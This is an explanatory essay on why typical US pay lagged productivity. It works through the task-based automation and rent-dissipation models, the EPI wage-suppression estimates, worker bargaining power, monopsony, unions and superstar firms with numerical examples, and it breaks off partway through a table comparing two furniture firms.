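$$Y = \left[(A_L L)^{\rho} + (A_H H)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where $A_L$ and $A_H$ measure how productive technology makes each group. If firms compete for workers, those without degrees earn

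$$w_L = A_L\left[1 + \left(\frac{A_H H}{A_L L}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

This wage rises when $A_H$ rises, because graduates and other workers are imperfect substitutes, so each kind of work is more valuable when there is more of the other. For example, a better-equipped engineer designs more products, which other workers then have to build and deliver.

Suppose an economy has equal numbers of graduates and other workers, with $\sigma = 2$ to keep the arithmetic easy. At first $A_L = 10$ and $A_H = 22.5$, so graduates earn $37.50 an hour and the others earn $25, a premium of 50%. A new technology then raises $A_H$ to 40 and leaves $A_L$ unchanged. Graduates now earn $60 and the others $30. The premium has doubled to 100%, but the other workers' pay has also risen by 20%.

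More people going to college also raises $w_L$, the wage of workers without degrees, because it increases $H/L$, the ratio of workers with degrees to workers without them. On this account, both $H/L$ and $A_H$, the productivity of workers with degrees, were rising over the past half-century, so real wages for workers without degrees should have risen steadily. But according to the Congressional Research Service, real wages fell for people with a high school diploma or less.

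Defenders of the model can explain the fall in pay for workers without degrees in a few ways. Technology might have made these workers less productive, lowering $A_L$, but it is hard to think of an invention that makes people worse at their existing work when they could choose not to use it. Some of the fall comes from the changing makeup of the group. Katz also gives unions and the minimum wage key roles alongside supply and demand. These additions may be right, but they attribute much of the fall to causes other than the race between technology and education.

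### Tasks instead of skills

In *What Does Human Capital Do?*, a review of Goldin and Katz's book, Acemoglu and Autor (2012) traced such problems to the book treating skills and tasks as the same thing. A skill is something a worker can do, while a task is a piece of work, such as welding a seam or typing an invoice. If a machine takes over a task, the worker keeps the skill but has fewer places to use it.

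Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model this in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022). In their model, making anything requires many tasks, and firms give each task to whichever group of workers or machine can do it most cheaply. The cheapest worker may not be the fastest. A nurse may file records faster than a clerk, but the hospital gives the filing to the clerk because an hour of the nurse's time costs more. Economists call this comparative advantage.

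The model distinguishes between technologies that the race model treats alike. Some raise output without taking tasks from workers, such as a better drill for a carpenter or a faster version of a machine that already does its task alone. Automation lets machines do tasks that previously only people could do. It has a displacement effect, since firms no longer need the people who did those tasks, and a productivity effect, since cheaper production lets the economy expand and raises the demand for labor in all the tasks that people still do.

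New kinds of work have the opposite effect because they create tasks that people do first. Katz notes that most current work is in job specialties that appeared after 1940. But more educated workers are more likely to do new work. *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026) compares American workers within the same occupation, industry and county. About 18% of workers are in new work, and those with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in it than high school graduates. Job titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 pay a premium of 4.7 log points, while titles from the 1970s pay slightly less than comparable older work. Both findings fit Hassan and colleagues' claim that technologies favor educated workers most when the technologies are new.

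### A wage that falls while output rises

In the version of the model in Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, the basic wage of group $g$ is

$$w_g = \left(\frac{y}{\ell_g}\right)^{1/\lambda}\Gamma_g^{\,1/\lambda}$$

The first term contains output per worker in the group, where $y$ is the economy's output and $\ell_g$ is the number of workers in the group. $\Gamma_g$ is the group's task share, the share of the economy's work that goes to it. $\lambda$ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. The paper sets it at 0.5, a low value, because tasks are poor substitutes for each other. For example, better paint on a car can't replace its brakes.

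Suppose a group of workers earns $20 an hour, and output per worker rises 10% while the group keeps all its tasks. Firms now want 10% more of the group's hours, but the number of workers hasn't changed, so the wage has to rise until firms want only the hours available. With $\lambda = 0.5$, this takes a 21% raise, to $24.20, because $1.10^2 = 1.21$. If the group instead loses 15% of its tasks to machines, its wage falls even though output still rises 10%.

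| | Before | Output up 10%, no tasks lost | Output up 10%, 15% of tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker (index) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Task share (index) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Hourly wage | $20.00 | $24.20 | $17.48 |

The last wage is $20 \times (1.10 \times 0.85)^2$, a cut of about 13%. A group that lost no tasks would get the full 21% raise, so the two groups' pay diverges quickly. The group that loses tasks avoids a pay cut only if its task share falls by no more than about 9% each period.

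The effect on wages depends heavily on output growth. If the same machines raised output by only 2%, the wage would be about $15. Workers therefore do worst under what economists call "so-so" automation, when machines are just good enough to replace them but save the firm little money. A highly productive machine takes over the same tasks but adds more to demand elsewhere.

The calculation leaves out what displaced workers do next. When their wage falls, firms find it cheaper to use them for tasks that other groups were doing. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these ripple effects. They reduce the displaced group's loss and spread part of it to workers whose tasks machines have not taken over.

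### Why machines go to the better-paid jobs

In the model so far, a worker who loses a task can find another that pays the same. Many workers can't, because some jobs pay rents, meaning wages above what the same person could earn elsewhere. A union contract, a licensing rule or an employer's wish to discourage slacking can create these rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo write the wage in task $x$ as $w_g\mu_{gx}$, where $w_g$ is the basic wage and $\mu_{gx}$ is 1 for a job without rents and 1.35 for a job that pays 35% more. They don't count extra pay for danger, unpleasantness or rare skills as rent.

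Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2023 slides for *Automation and Rent Dissipation* use the example of a group of workers who can either weld or make deliveries. If delivery pays $20 an hour, welding pays $27, and a machine could do either job for $23, the firm automates welding, saving $4 an hour, and leaves deliveries to people. The machine is equally good at both jobs, so the firm uses it for welding only because the welders' pay includes a rent.

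A welder displaced by a machine takes a delivery job at $20 an hour, $7 less than before. In a competitive market without rents, welding would also have paid $20, and no firm would have bought the machine.

The economy as a whole loses $3 an hour, because it spends $23 on machinery to free an hour of work that is worth $20 in deliveries. This equals the worker's $7 loss minus the firm's $4 saving. If the machine cost $15, the welder would still lose $7, but the firm would save $12 and the economy would gain $5. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of these better-paid jobs rent dissipation. It can cancel part of the gain from a good machine, or all of the gain from a mediocre one.

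In nineteenth-century canneries, specialized tinsmiths with strong bargaining power sealed the caps on cans. James Cox developed a mechanical capper around 1870, partly to get around them, and canneries could run it with unorganized workers on ordinary wages. The capper replaced some of the tinsmiths although it was less productive than they were, and wages in the canneries became more equal as the tinsmiths' high-paid jobs disappeared.

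The earlier wage cut is larger if the lost jobs paid rents, meaning more than the basic wage. Suppose 15 of the group's 100 workers are welders earning $27 and the rest earn $20, so average pay is $21.05. The group then loses the welding jobs, which are 15% of its tasks. Output again rises 10% and the basic wage again falls to $17.48, but now all 100 workers earn it, so average pay falls by 17% instead of 13%.

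This version of the theory also predicts that pay changes within an exposed group will be U-shaped from the lowest-paid workers to the highest-paid. The lowest-paid workers have no rents to lose, so their pay falls only with the basic wage. Pay falls further toward the upper middle of the group, where the jobs with rents are. At the very top it may fall less, if some of the best jobs are impossible to automate. Theories in which technology rewards skill usually predict instead that inequality rises within groups as well as between them.

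### The estimates for 1980 to 2016

To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the United States. They took each group's pay from the 1980 census and surveys for 2015–2017. They had no record of which workers had lost tasks to machines, so they estimated this from three pieces of information.

They began with the industries each group worked in during 1980 and how far the group specialized in routine jobs within them. They then used the spread of industrial robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery to estimate how much automation had cut the labor share in each of 49 industries. These three measures explain about half of the differences between industries in the decline of the labor share after 1987. A group counts as heavily exposed if it did routine work in industries where automation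 cut the labor share a lot.

Groups with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks, while groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of theirs. An extra 10 percentage points of lost tasks was associated with about 24% lower pay relative to other groups, or about 20% after allowing for education, sex and how different industries fared.

The U-shape appears in the data too. For each 10 points of lost tasks, pay fell about 16% in the lower part of an exposed group and 25% to 30% between its 70th and 90th percentiles. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the fall at the 30th percentile as the change in the basic wage and the extra fall above it as lost rents. By that interpretation, about a fifth of the average loss came from rents.

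They checked this by looking at the kinds of jobs the exposed groups had left. These groups moved out of jobs that paid well for a worker's characteristics, jobs whose holders took large pay cuts after layoffs, and jobs that people seldom quit. If the high pay only made up for bad conditions, there would be little reason to expect low quit rates. Across these measures, the lost jobs paid between 19% and 45% more than the workers' alternatives, with a central estimate of 35%.

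Acemoglu and Restrepo then used the full model to add up the effects of automation one at a time.

| Effects included | Share of the change in pay between groups explained |
|---|---|
| Shifts between industries | 6.7% |
| Also tasks lost to machines | 63.5% |
| Also ripple effects | 41.8% |
| Also lost rents | 51.9% |

Automation accounts for 52% of the rise in inequality between groups of workers, with 42 percentage points coming from weaker demand for displaced workers and 10 from their lost rents. The share would be much higher if displaced workers did not compete for other workers' tasks, which shifts more than half of the direct loss from weaker demand onto those workers. Displaced workers bear all of the lost rents themselves.

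The model also gives the change in real pay that automation alone would have caused.

| Real hourly pay, 1980–2016 | Actual change | Automation, before lost rents | Automation, after lost rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men without a degree | −6.5% | −2.4% | −8.0% |
| Women without a degree | +10.6% | +2.4% | −2.2% |
| Average across all workers | +29.2% | +4.5% | +0.5% |

For men, the model's result is close to what happened, and lost rents account for most of it. On its own, the model explains women's pay badly, though it isn't meant to be a complete explanation. Something other than automation must have raised the pay of women without degrees by a good deal more than automation lowered it.

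In the last row, automation has almost no effect on average pay. Total factor productivity, or output per unit of labor and capital combined, rose by about a third over the period. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cheaper production through automation added 3 percentage points, and that moving workers out of high-rent jobs removed 2.7 of them. By this estimate, the loss of rents, or rent dissipation, offset 90% of the gain. Their lower estimate, 60%, assumes that the lost jobs paid rents of 20% instead of 35%.

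The range therefore comes from two assumptions about rents, and the data are consistent with a wider range. The standard error on the 35% estimate is 12 points, so a rent of 50% is possible, and at that level automation would have reduced total factor productivity by about 0.5%. The claim that the net gain was small looks safer than the claim that 60% to 90% of the gross gain disappeared.

In the model, automation raised GDP by 14.4% but consumption by only about 0.5%, because nearly all the extra output went into making the machines. On this account, net productivity would hardly have changed, so Stansbury and Summers' test would have had little chance of detecting automation.

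### What the estimates depend on

The biggest weakness is that the data don't show which workers lost tasks to machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that only routine tasks were automated, and that within an industry every group lost its routine tasks at the same rate. Their method therefore treats a factory that installed robots in 1990 the same as a competitor that never did. If something else hurt the same people in the same industries, such as imports or weaker unions, the method may attribute part of the damage to automation. Controls for manufacturing employment and industry growth reduce this risk but don't remove it. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest using records that link workers to their firms and to the firms' technology.

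They also assume that automation cuts the cost of every task it takes over by 30%, a figure that comes from industrial robots in manufacturing. Office software might save much more or much less. Doubling the saving would roughly double the 3% productivity gain, so this assumption affects the productivity results more than the estimates of lost pay.

The waste depends on rents that don't adjust. The welders in the example could have offered to work for $22, kept their jobs and saved the economy the cost of the machine. Rigid union scales or licensing rules may prevent that, and Acemoglu and Restrepo show that the waste remains if rents adjust only partly. As evidence that rents did not fully adjust, they point out that estimates based on the pay workers lost are similar to estimates based on the jobs they left. If the threat of automation had cut pay within existing jobs, the estimates based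 on pay should have been larger. But the estimates are so imprecise that they might not clearly show this even if many welders had accepted lower pay to keep their jobs.

The estimates have also changed between versions. In their 2022 paper, which assumed a competitive labor market with no rents, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed about 50% of the change in pay between groups to automation. In their 2023 slides, they attributed 60% to automation, including 16 percentage points from lost rents, and estimated a net effect on total factor productivity of −0.7%. In the 2025 version, automation's share is 52%, including 10 points from lost rents, and the productivity effect is +0.3%. Automation accounts for a large part of inequality between groups in all three versions, but the contribution from rents is much less settled.

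These percentages describe differences in average pay between 500 groups of workers, not shares of the gap between productivity and typical pay. Much of that gap comes from inequality among earners, and part of that inequality is within groups, where this kind of automation tends to reduce it. The pay of chief executives and bankers, for example, needs a different explanation.

### EPI's objection about timing

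Mishel and Bivens think technology explains very little of the gap between productivity and typical pay. In their own accounting, which emphasizes policy, they assign automation an effect of zero since 1995, arguing that the signs economists once used to detect its effects had faded by then.

Growth had slowed in both the college premium and the high-paid professional occupations that economists had expected to benefit from computers. The gap between the median worker and the 10th percentile had been stable or shrinking since about 1987, although a simple skills explanation implies that the least educated would keep falling behind. Yet pay at the 95th percentile kept growing faster than median pay. Mishel and Bivens also cite research finding that the fastest-growing occupations were not the ones where relative pay rose. They don't attribute rising inequality before 1995 to automation either,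 noting that inequality surged in the early 1980s, before there was much computer automation.

These points weaken the race model more than the task model. The race model works through the education premium, so a flat premium is a direct problem for it. The task model can allow for a flat premium, since automation may displace graduates in one industry and workers without degrees in another. It can also allow for a stable gap at the bottom, because cleaners and cooks do work that has been hard to automate.

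The objection about timing is more serious. Acemoglu and Restrepo measure a single change in pay between 1980 and 2016, so we can't tell from their 52% whether automation's effect came mostly before or after 1995. They find what they call suggestive evidence that lost rents were larger early in the period, which would make sense if firms automated the most overpaid jobs first. If the displacement of workers also came mainly in the early years, the 52% would reflect a shock that was largely over before productivity surged in the late 1990s, and EPI's figure of zero for later years would be closer to the truth.

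The labor share began its big fall after 2000, when industries were still adding robots and software. Automation helps explain differences between industries over the period from 1987 to 2016. Mishel and Bivens argue that the link between automation and the falling labor share fits the data no better than the link between automation and wage inequality. Settling the disagreement would require separate estimates of automation and its effects for each decade.

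### Can a smaller labor share raise pay?

A falling labor share sounds like bad news for workers, but average pay also depends on how much output there is to share. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, start from the same accounting identity as before, with average pay $w$ equal to the labor share $\lambda$ times output per hour. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in the task model.) They then treat output as something that changes with the labor share, because automating more tasks changes both. With the amount of capital held fixed,

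$$\frac{\partial \ln w}{\partial \lambda} = \frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{\partial \ln Y}{\partial \lambda}$$

A larger labor share raises average pay directly by giving workers more of the output, but it reduces output if it means leaving useful capital idle. Average pay is highest at the labor share where these two effects cancel. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, this share depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. If the actual share is higher, more automation raises average pay.

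Suppose workers produce $50 of output an hour and receive 60% of it, or $30. Automation lowers their share to 57%. Average pay then rises if output per hour goes above $52.63 and falls if it stays below that. The theorem does not guarantee that output will rise that much, so the conclusion depends on the estimates.

Autor and Kausik fit a standard production function to data from the United States and eleven other rich countries. They conclude that a lower labor share would raise average pay in all twelve. For the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share raises average pay by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labor share. In the other countries the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they estimate that this held wage growth back by about 6%.

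The American effect seems too large. In the example, cutting the labor share from 60% to 57% would raise pay by about 12%, to $33.60. Output per hour would then have to rise 18%, to nearly $59, from automating a fairly small part of the economy's work, without any extra capital. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the gross cost savings from 36 years of automation at 3%.

The choice of units may be part of the reason. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1, close to the 0.92 that Autor and Kausik estimate for the United States, their formula for the percentage effect of the labor share on pay reduces to $1 - \lambda \ln k$, where $k$ is capital per hour worked. With a labor share of 0.6 and $180 of capital per hour, the result is −2.1, so a smaller labor share raises pay. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars makes $k$ equal to 0.18 and the result +2.0, so a smaller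 share lowers pay even though the economy is the same. This problem does not affect the theorem, but it makes the estimates weak evidence that the labor share is too high.

Autor and Kausik limit their result to average pay, so pay can still fall in some sectors and inequality can still rise. They also note that income from capital goes mostly to people who own a lot of it. The result also assumes competition. If the labor share falls because firms gain market power or take rents from workers, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall.

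In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation in a competitive labor market always raises average pay, even while it cuts the pay of the workers it displaces. They estimate that automation raised average pay in the United States by 4.5% over 36 years, before counting the loss of rents, which are pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. Counting those losses reduces the gain to 0.5%, so the average worker's benefit depends largely on whether the automated jobs had paid rents.

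## The view that workers lost bargaining power

Workers can lose rents, the pay they get above what they could earn elsewhere, even when no machine takes over their tasks. A company may stop bargaining with its union, or hand its cleaning to a contractor that pays less for the same work. Some economists think that changes like these, and the policies that allowed them, held down typical pay more than technology did.

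### Mishel and Bivens's list of causes

Mishel and Bivens give the most detailed version of this argument in their International Productivity Monitor article. They call slow wage growth "wage suppression" rather than "wage stagnation" because they think policymakers and employers set out to lower labor costs. Between 1979 and 2017, median hourly compensation rose 13%, from $20.48 to $23.15 in 2019 dollars, while net productivity rose 56%. They calculate that the median would have reached $33.10 if it had kept pace with productivity.

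| Cause | Estimated loss of median pay by 2017 |
|---|---|
| Excess unemployment | 10.0% |
| Weaker collective bargaining | 7.9% |
| Trade with low-wage countries | 5.6% |
| Large buyers squeezing their suppliers | 3.4% |
| Noncompete agreements | 2.25% |
| Outsourcing | 2.25% |
| Treating employees as independent contractors | 1.0% |
| Weaker overtime rules | 0.3% |

The first three add up to 23.5 points, or 55% of the gap. The other five add 9.2 points, or 21%.

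The unemployment estimate uses earlier work by Bivens and Ben Zipperer on how fast pay grows when jobs are scarce. Each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered the median wage by about 0.46% before 2008 and about 0.30% afterwards. Unemployment averaged 6.3% over the period, and Mishel and Bivens compare this with 5.5%, the rate they think the economy could have sustained without rising inflation. The annual losses are small, but the method assumes that workers never make them up, so they accumulate to 10%. With a sustainable rate of 5.0%, the loss is 18.3%, and economists can't measure that rate to within half a point, so the estimate is much less certain than it looks.

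The estimate for unions relies on a model by Nicole Fortin, Thomas Lemieux and Neil Lloyd. It counts the pay lost by both union members and nonunion workers, since some nonunion employers used to match union contracts or raise wages to keep a union out. By this estimate, the decline of unions lowered the median worker's pay by 7.9% and the median man's by 11.6%. Men lost more because 31.5% of them belonged to unions in 1979, compared with 18.8% of women. The model infers the effect on nonunion workers from how their pay varies with union membership around them. If industries that lost unions were also losing work to machines, the estimate may include some of the damage from machines.

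The trade estimate comes from Bivens's 2013 calculation that imports from low-wage countries reduced pay for workers without a degree by about 5.6%. Using a different method, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that each $1,000 of such imports per worker lowers wages by 0.7%, which implies the same loss at the 2016 level of about $8,000 per worker. But Bivens attributes most of the loss to the United States specializing in goods that need less labor and more capital. That could lower pay even if workers had as much bargaining power as before, so the estimate is weak evidence for the bargaining-power explanation.

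The smaller estimates are closer to educated guesses. After Oregon banned noncompete agreements for low-wage workers in 2008, hourly workers' pay rose 2.2% to 3.1%, and more than 4% in two occupations with pay close to the median. Mishel and Bivens take 4.5% as the effect and assume that use of these agreements has doubled since 1979, which gives an estimate of 2.25%. For outsourcing, they assume that 15% of jobs moved to contractors that pay 15% less.

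### Whether the shares add up

The $33.10 figure is miscalculated. It is 43% more than the 2017 median of $23.15, but the 43 points are a percentage of 1979 pay. If the 1979 median of $20.48 had grown 56%, it would have reached about $32, which is 38% more than the median worker received in 2017. The losses in the table are percentages of 2017 pay, so they should be compared with 38%. The three main causes then explain about 62% of the gap instead of 55%, and all eight explain 86% instead of 76%.

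Percentage losses compound, and if the losses from the eight causes are multiplied together instead of added, they explain nearly the whole gap. That share seems too high, since Mishel and Bivens also blame wage theft, forced arbitration and deregulation, whose effects they couldn't quantify. It would leave almost none of the gap for technology to explain.

The most likely reason is that the causes overlap. High unemployment makes unions harder to organize. When a company outsources its cleaners, they may lose a union contract, and the estimates for outsourcing and union decline could both count that loss. The overlap between trade and union decline is probably small, because the decline of manufacturing jobs explains only about 15% to 20% of the decline of unions, or at most 1.6 of the 7.9 points.

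Mishel and Bivens accept that adding the estimates may overstate the total, but they think the causes are at least as likely to amplify each other. A worker who can't join a union is worse off if a noncompete agreement also stops her from quitting. However, amplification can also make the sum too large. Suppose weak unions alone would cost workers 5% of their pay, high unemployment alone would cost 5%, and the two together cost 15%. Restoring either unions or full employment would recover 10%, so adding the two estimates gives 20%. The total is evidence that these causes could explain a large part of the gap, but it doesn't establish that they explain three-quarters of it.

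### How much extra pay workers lost

Stansbury and Summers estimated the total loss of bargaining power in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis* (Brookings, 2020). They define worker power as the ability to get paid more than the market would otherwise pay, and they measure it by that extra pay, called rents. Union members, employees of large firms and workers in industries such as mining and utilities all earn more than similar people elsewhere.

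In 1982, union members earned about 21 log points more than comparable workers, which is about $5.70 of a $30 hourly wage. Stansbury and Summers multiply this kind of premium by the number of people who receive it. They count only half of the premiums for large firms and high-paying industries, because the rest may reflect more capable workers or worse working conditions.

| Workers' rents as a share of net output, nonfinancial corporations | 1982 | 2016 |
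|---|---|---|
| From unions | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| From working at large firms | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| From working in high-paying industries | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Total | 11.7% | 5.9% |

The labor share in these companies fell 4.4 percentage points over the same years, so the loss of rents is large enough to explain the whole decline. Since 1984, rents have fallen by 8 percentage points as a share of compensation for workers without a four-year degree, compared with 5.6 points for graduates.

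Stansbury and Summers argue that most of the rents workers lost went to firms' owners. Industries in which workers' rents fell while returns to capital rose account for 73% of the decline. If foreign competition had destroyed the rents, profits in those industries should have fallen too. But automation could produce the same pattern if, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argue, firms use machines to replace the workers who earn rents.

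### Low unemployment without inflation

Stansbury and Summers think their explanation has an advantage over its rivals because it also accounts for the unusually low unemployment of recent decades. Economists used to expect inflation to speed up if unemployment fell below about 5%. Unemployment was below that level for nearly half of the years from 1997 to 2019, and at or below 4% from May 2018 to February 2020, yet inflation stayed low.

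If workers have little power, employers can fill jobs without offering large raises, so unemployment can fall further before wages and prices rise quickly. Lower labor costs also encourage firms to hire, and fewer people stay unemployed waiting for a well-paid job. Growing monopoly power should instead raise unemployment, since a monopolist raises prices and produces less. Stansbury and Summers also find that unemployment fell more in the states and industries where workers lost more power.

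Mishel and Bivens assume that the sustainable unemployment rate averaged 5.5% over the whole period. If that rate fell as workers lost power, the Federal Reserve had less room to reduce unemployment in the 1980s than they assume, and more room in the 2010s. Their 10% estimate could still be right for the whole period, but more of the avoidable loss would have occurred in the later years.

### How the productivity link can survive

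A loss of worker power is compatible with Stansbury and Summers's earlier finding that typical pay still grew faster when productivity did. Suppose a worker earns $28 an hour, a going wage of $25 plus a $3 rent. Over several decades, productivity growth raises the going wage 40%, to $35, while the rent disappears. The worker's pay has risen only 25%, from $28 to $35, although the going wage rose as much as productivity did. If productivity had grown faster, the worker would have earned more.

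The loss of rents therefore appears in the constant term of their regression, not in the coefficient on productivity. They also point out that one finding concerns the going wage, which depends on productivity across the whole economy, and the other concerns rents, which depend on how well a particular firm or industry is doing. That second link has weakened within manufacturing industries. However, their later study with Greenspon found that the national link between productivity and pay had almost vanished for nonsupervisory workers since 1997, which a steady loss of rents wouldn't cause by itself.

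### Employers' power to set wages

Workers' bargaining power matters more if employers can pay less than an hour of work is worth. Economists call this power monopsony. The idea goes back to Joan Robinson's 1933 book. As Card (2022) describes it, a firm in her account both raises its prices above cost and holds wages below what workers bring in. Firms can have this power even in a town with more than one employer, if people find it hard to change jobs or prefer one workplace to another.

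Suppose a firm has ten workers at $20 an hour. To attract an eleventh it has to offer $21, and it has to raise everyone else to $21 too. The new worker costs $21 plus $10 in raises, or $31, so the firm will hire only if an extra worker brings in at least $31. In general, a firm that maximizes profit hires until

$$MRP_L = w\left(1+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $MRP_L$ is the revenue from one more hour of work, $w$ is the wage, and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage of workers the firm gains when it raises pay by 1%. The markdown is $MRP_L/w$. If workers would all leave over a tiny pay cut, $\varepsilon$ is infinite and the markdown is 1, meaning that workers receive all of the revenue from their last hour.

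Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022), in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, estimated markdowns for American factories from government records. Economists can't observe $MRP_L$ directly, but they can estimate how much output rises when a factory uses more labor or more materials, and compare this with what the factory spends on each:

$$\text{markdown} = \frac{\theta_L/s_L}{\theta_M/s_M}$$

The $\theta$ terms are the percentage rise in output from 1% more labor or materials, and the $s$ terms are each input's share of revenue. If a factory has power over its prices, the ratio $\theta/s$ rises for both inputs. If it also has power over wages, the labor ratio rises further. For example, if the labor ratio is 1.8 and the materials ratio is 1.2, the markdown is 1.8/1.2 = 1.5. The method assumes that factories have no power over the price of materials, and errors in estimating $\theta$ lead to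 errors in the markdown.

Yeh and colleagues find an average markdown of 1.53, so workers receive about 65 cents of each extra dollar they bring in. This markdown implies that a factory that cut pay by 1% would lose only about 1.9% of its workers. Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey (2022), in *Labor Market Power*, instead use data on how firms adjusted pay and employment after changes in state corporate taxes. In their model, employers' power lowers output by 20.9%.

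These figures describe how much power employers have, but only an increase in that power could have widened the gap between productivity and pay. Yeh and colleagues find that the markdown for manufacturing as a whole fell from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and has risen sharply since. Monopsony is therefore a poor explanation for the fall in typical pay in the 1980s, but a better one for the fall in the labor share after 2000. Of the studies Mishel and Bivens cite, two find that employers' power has grown since the late 1990s and one finds no change between 2003 and 2012. Stansbury and Summers add that local job markets have become less concentrated.

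Mishel and Bivens conclude that employers have always had this power, but that the unions, labor laws and tight job markets that used to limit it have weakened. Under monopsony, those limits need not reduce employment. If the law sets a minimum wage of $21, the firm in the example has to pay its first ten workers $21 anyway, so an eleventh costs only $21 instead of $31 and the firm may hire more people. Equitable Growth's *Wage and employment implications of U.S. labor market monopsony* makes this argument for both unions and minimum wages. The argument fails if the minimum is higher than what the workers bring in.

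### Unions and inequality

Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, used polls of about 980,000 people, mostly by Gallup, that had asked since the 1930s whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. Union households consistently had incomes 10 to 20 log points higher than comparable non-union households, and the advantage was larger for less educated people.

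Researchers estimated how unequal incomes would have been if every union household had earned what similar nonunion households did. By this measure, unions account for 24% of the fall in the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, between 1936 and 1968. The decline of unions accounts for about 10% of the rise from 1968 to 2014.

Farber and colleagues also attribute about 80% of the rise in the college premium since 1968 to unions. But they measure the premium in household income, where it rose only about 7 log points, 5.5 of which they attribute to unions. In EPI's data on median wages, the premium for individual graduates rose about 20 log points between 1979 and 2019. If unions also accounted for 5.5 points of that rise, they would explain roughly a quarter of it.

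These calculations leave out any effect of unions on nonunion workers. To include it, Farber and colleagues compared years with higher and lower union membership, controlling for the supply of graduates. When membership was 10 percentage points higher, the labor share was about 4 points higher. They treat this as an upper bound because many other things changed along with unions. Comparing states gives a much smaller effect, 0.4 to 0.6 points for the same difference in membership. A 15-point fall in membership would lower the labor share by about 6 points on the national estimate but by less than 1 point on the state estimate.

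The state estimate is less open to the objection that technology caused both changes, because it removes the effect of any technology that reached every state equally. But it also leaves out anything unions did for workers nationwide, such as winning better federal laws. The true effect is probably between the two estimates, which are far apart.

The strongest evidence that unions themselves reduced inequality comes from the 1930s and 1940s. The government legalized union organizing in 1935 and promoted unions at defense contractors during the Second World War. States where these policies had more effect gained more union members, and inequality fell more there. Defense production during the Korean War, when the government didn't promote unions in the same way, had no such effect. Unions were growing quickly with government support in the 1930s and 1940s, and their later decline may not have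 raised inequality by the same amount.

### The minimum wage

The falling value of the federal minimum wage explains little of the gap between productivity and median pay. Few middle earners are paid close enough to the minimum for it to affect them, and Mishel and Bivens put its effect on the median at zero. It matters more for low-paid workers, many of whom have no degree. The gap between median pay and pay at the 10th percentile grew in the 1980s, and Mishel and Bivens attribute most of that growth to high unemployment and the falling value of the minimum wage. A higher minimum may encourage some firms to buy robots.

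### Did machines and imports weaken the unions?

The main objection to this account is that bargaining power may have depended on technology and trade. A union can win higher pay only if the employer can't easily replace its members. If the employer can buy robots or move production to Mexico, the union has to settle for less, and workers have less reason to join. Stansbury and Summers accept that technology and trade weakened workers' bargaining power to some extent.

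Some economists doubt that imports and new machines were the main cause of workers' loss of bargaining power, because union membership fell at similar rates in manufacturing, construction, retail and trucking, although imports and machines affected these industries very differently. In manufacturing, workers' rents (pay above what they could earn elsewhere) fell most in the industries where low-wage imports grew least. And according to a survey that Mishel and Bivens cite, nonunion workers have become more interested in joining a union since the late 1970s, so the fall in membership doesn't simply reflect weaker demand for unions.

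They also reply that other rich countries had access to the same machines and traded with the same low-wage countries, yet union membership and labor's share of income fell less in most of them. In the same issue of the International Productivity Monitor, Andreas Teichgräber and John Van Reenen find that median pay fell behind productivity much less in Britain than in the United States. Andrew Sharpe and James Ashwell find that the Canadian gap has narrowed since 2000, which they link to workers' bargaining power no longer declining.

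These comparisons show that technology didn't make the American outcome inevitable, though it may still have had a large effect. The same robot may put a worker out of a job where unions are weak and lead to her retraining where they are strong, in which case the robot and the weak union both caused the job loss. Britain is also an awkward example for the bargaining power view, since its unions lost a great many members after 1979, yet its gap between productivity and pay grew less than the American one.

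### Applying the argument to AI

Bivens and Zipperer apply the argument to AI in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, which EPI published in March 2024. They share Mishel and Bivens's view that policy, not technology, held down pay, and add that blaming technology distracts from those policies. They conclude that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position, whatever effects AI turns out to have.

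More bargaining power would probably help workers get a share of the gains from AI while employers still need them. But the argument relies on the past, when most employers couldn't replace most of their workers. If AI can do a job well for much less than the worker's wage, a threat to strike or quit puts less pressure on the employer, even with a strong union and supportive laws. Bargaining power is therefore more likely to help workers whose jobs AI makes more productive than those whose jobs it can take over completely.

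## The view that a few highly profitable firms took the gains

Some firms produce much more per hour of work than their competitors while paying similar wages, so a smaller share of their output goes to workers. When customers switch to these firms, the labor share of the whole economy falls, even if wages stay the same at every firm. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, call these companies superstar firms. Other economists put more weight on market power, a company's ability to charge well above what its product costs to make.

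### Two firms paying the same wage

Suppose two furniture makers both pay $30 an hour. An hour of work adds $40 of value at the older firm and $75 at the star firm, which has better machines and software. Customers then move to the star firm.

| One day | Older firm | Star | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: hours worked | 300 | 160 | 460 |
| Before: output | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Before: pay | $9,000 | $4,800 | $13,800 |
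| Before: labor share | 75% | 40% | 57.5% |
| After: hours worked | 150 | 320 | 470 |
| After: output | $6,000 | $24,000 | $30,000 |
| After: pay | $4,500 | $9,600 | $14,100 |
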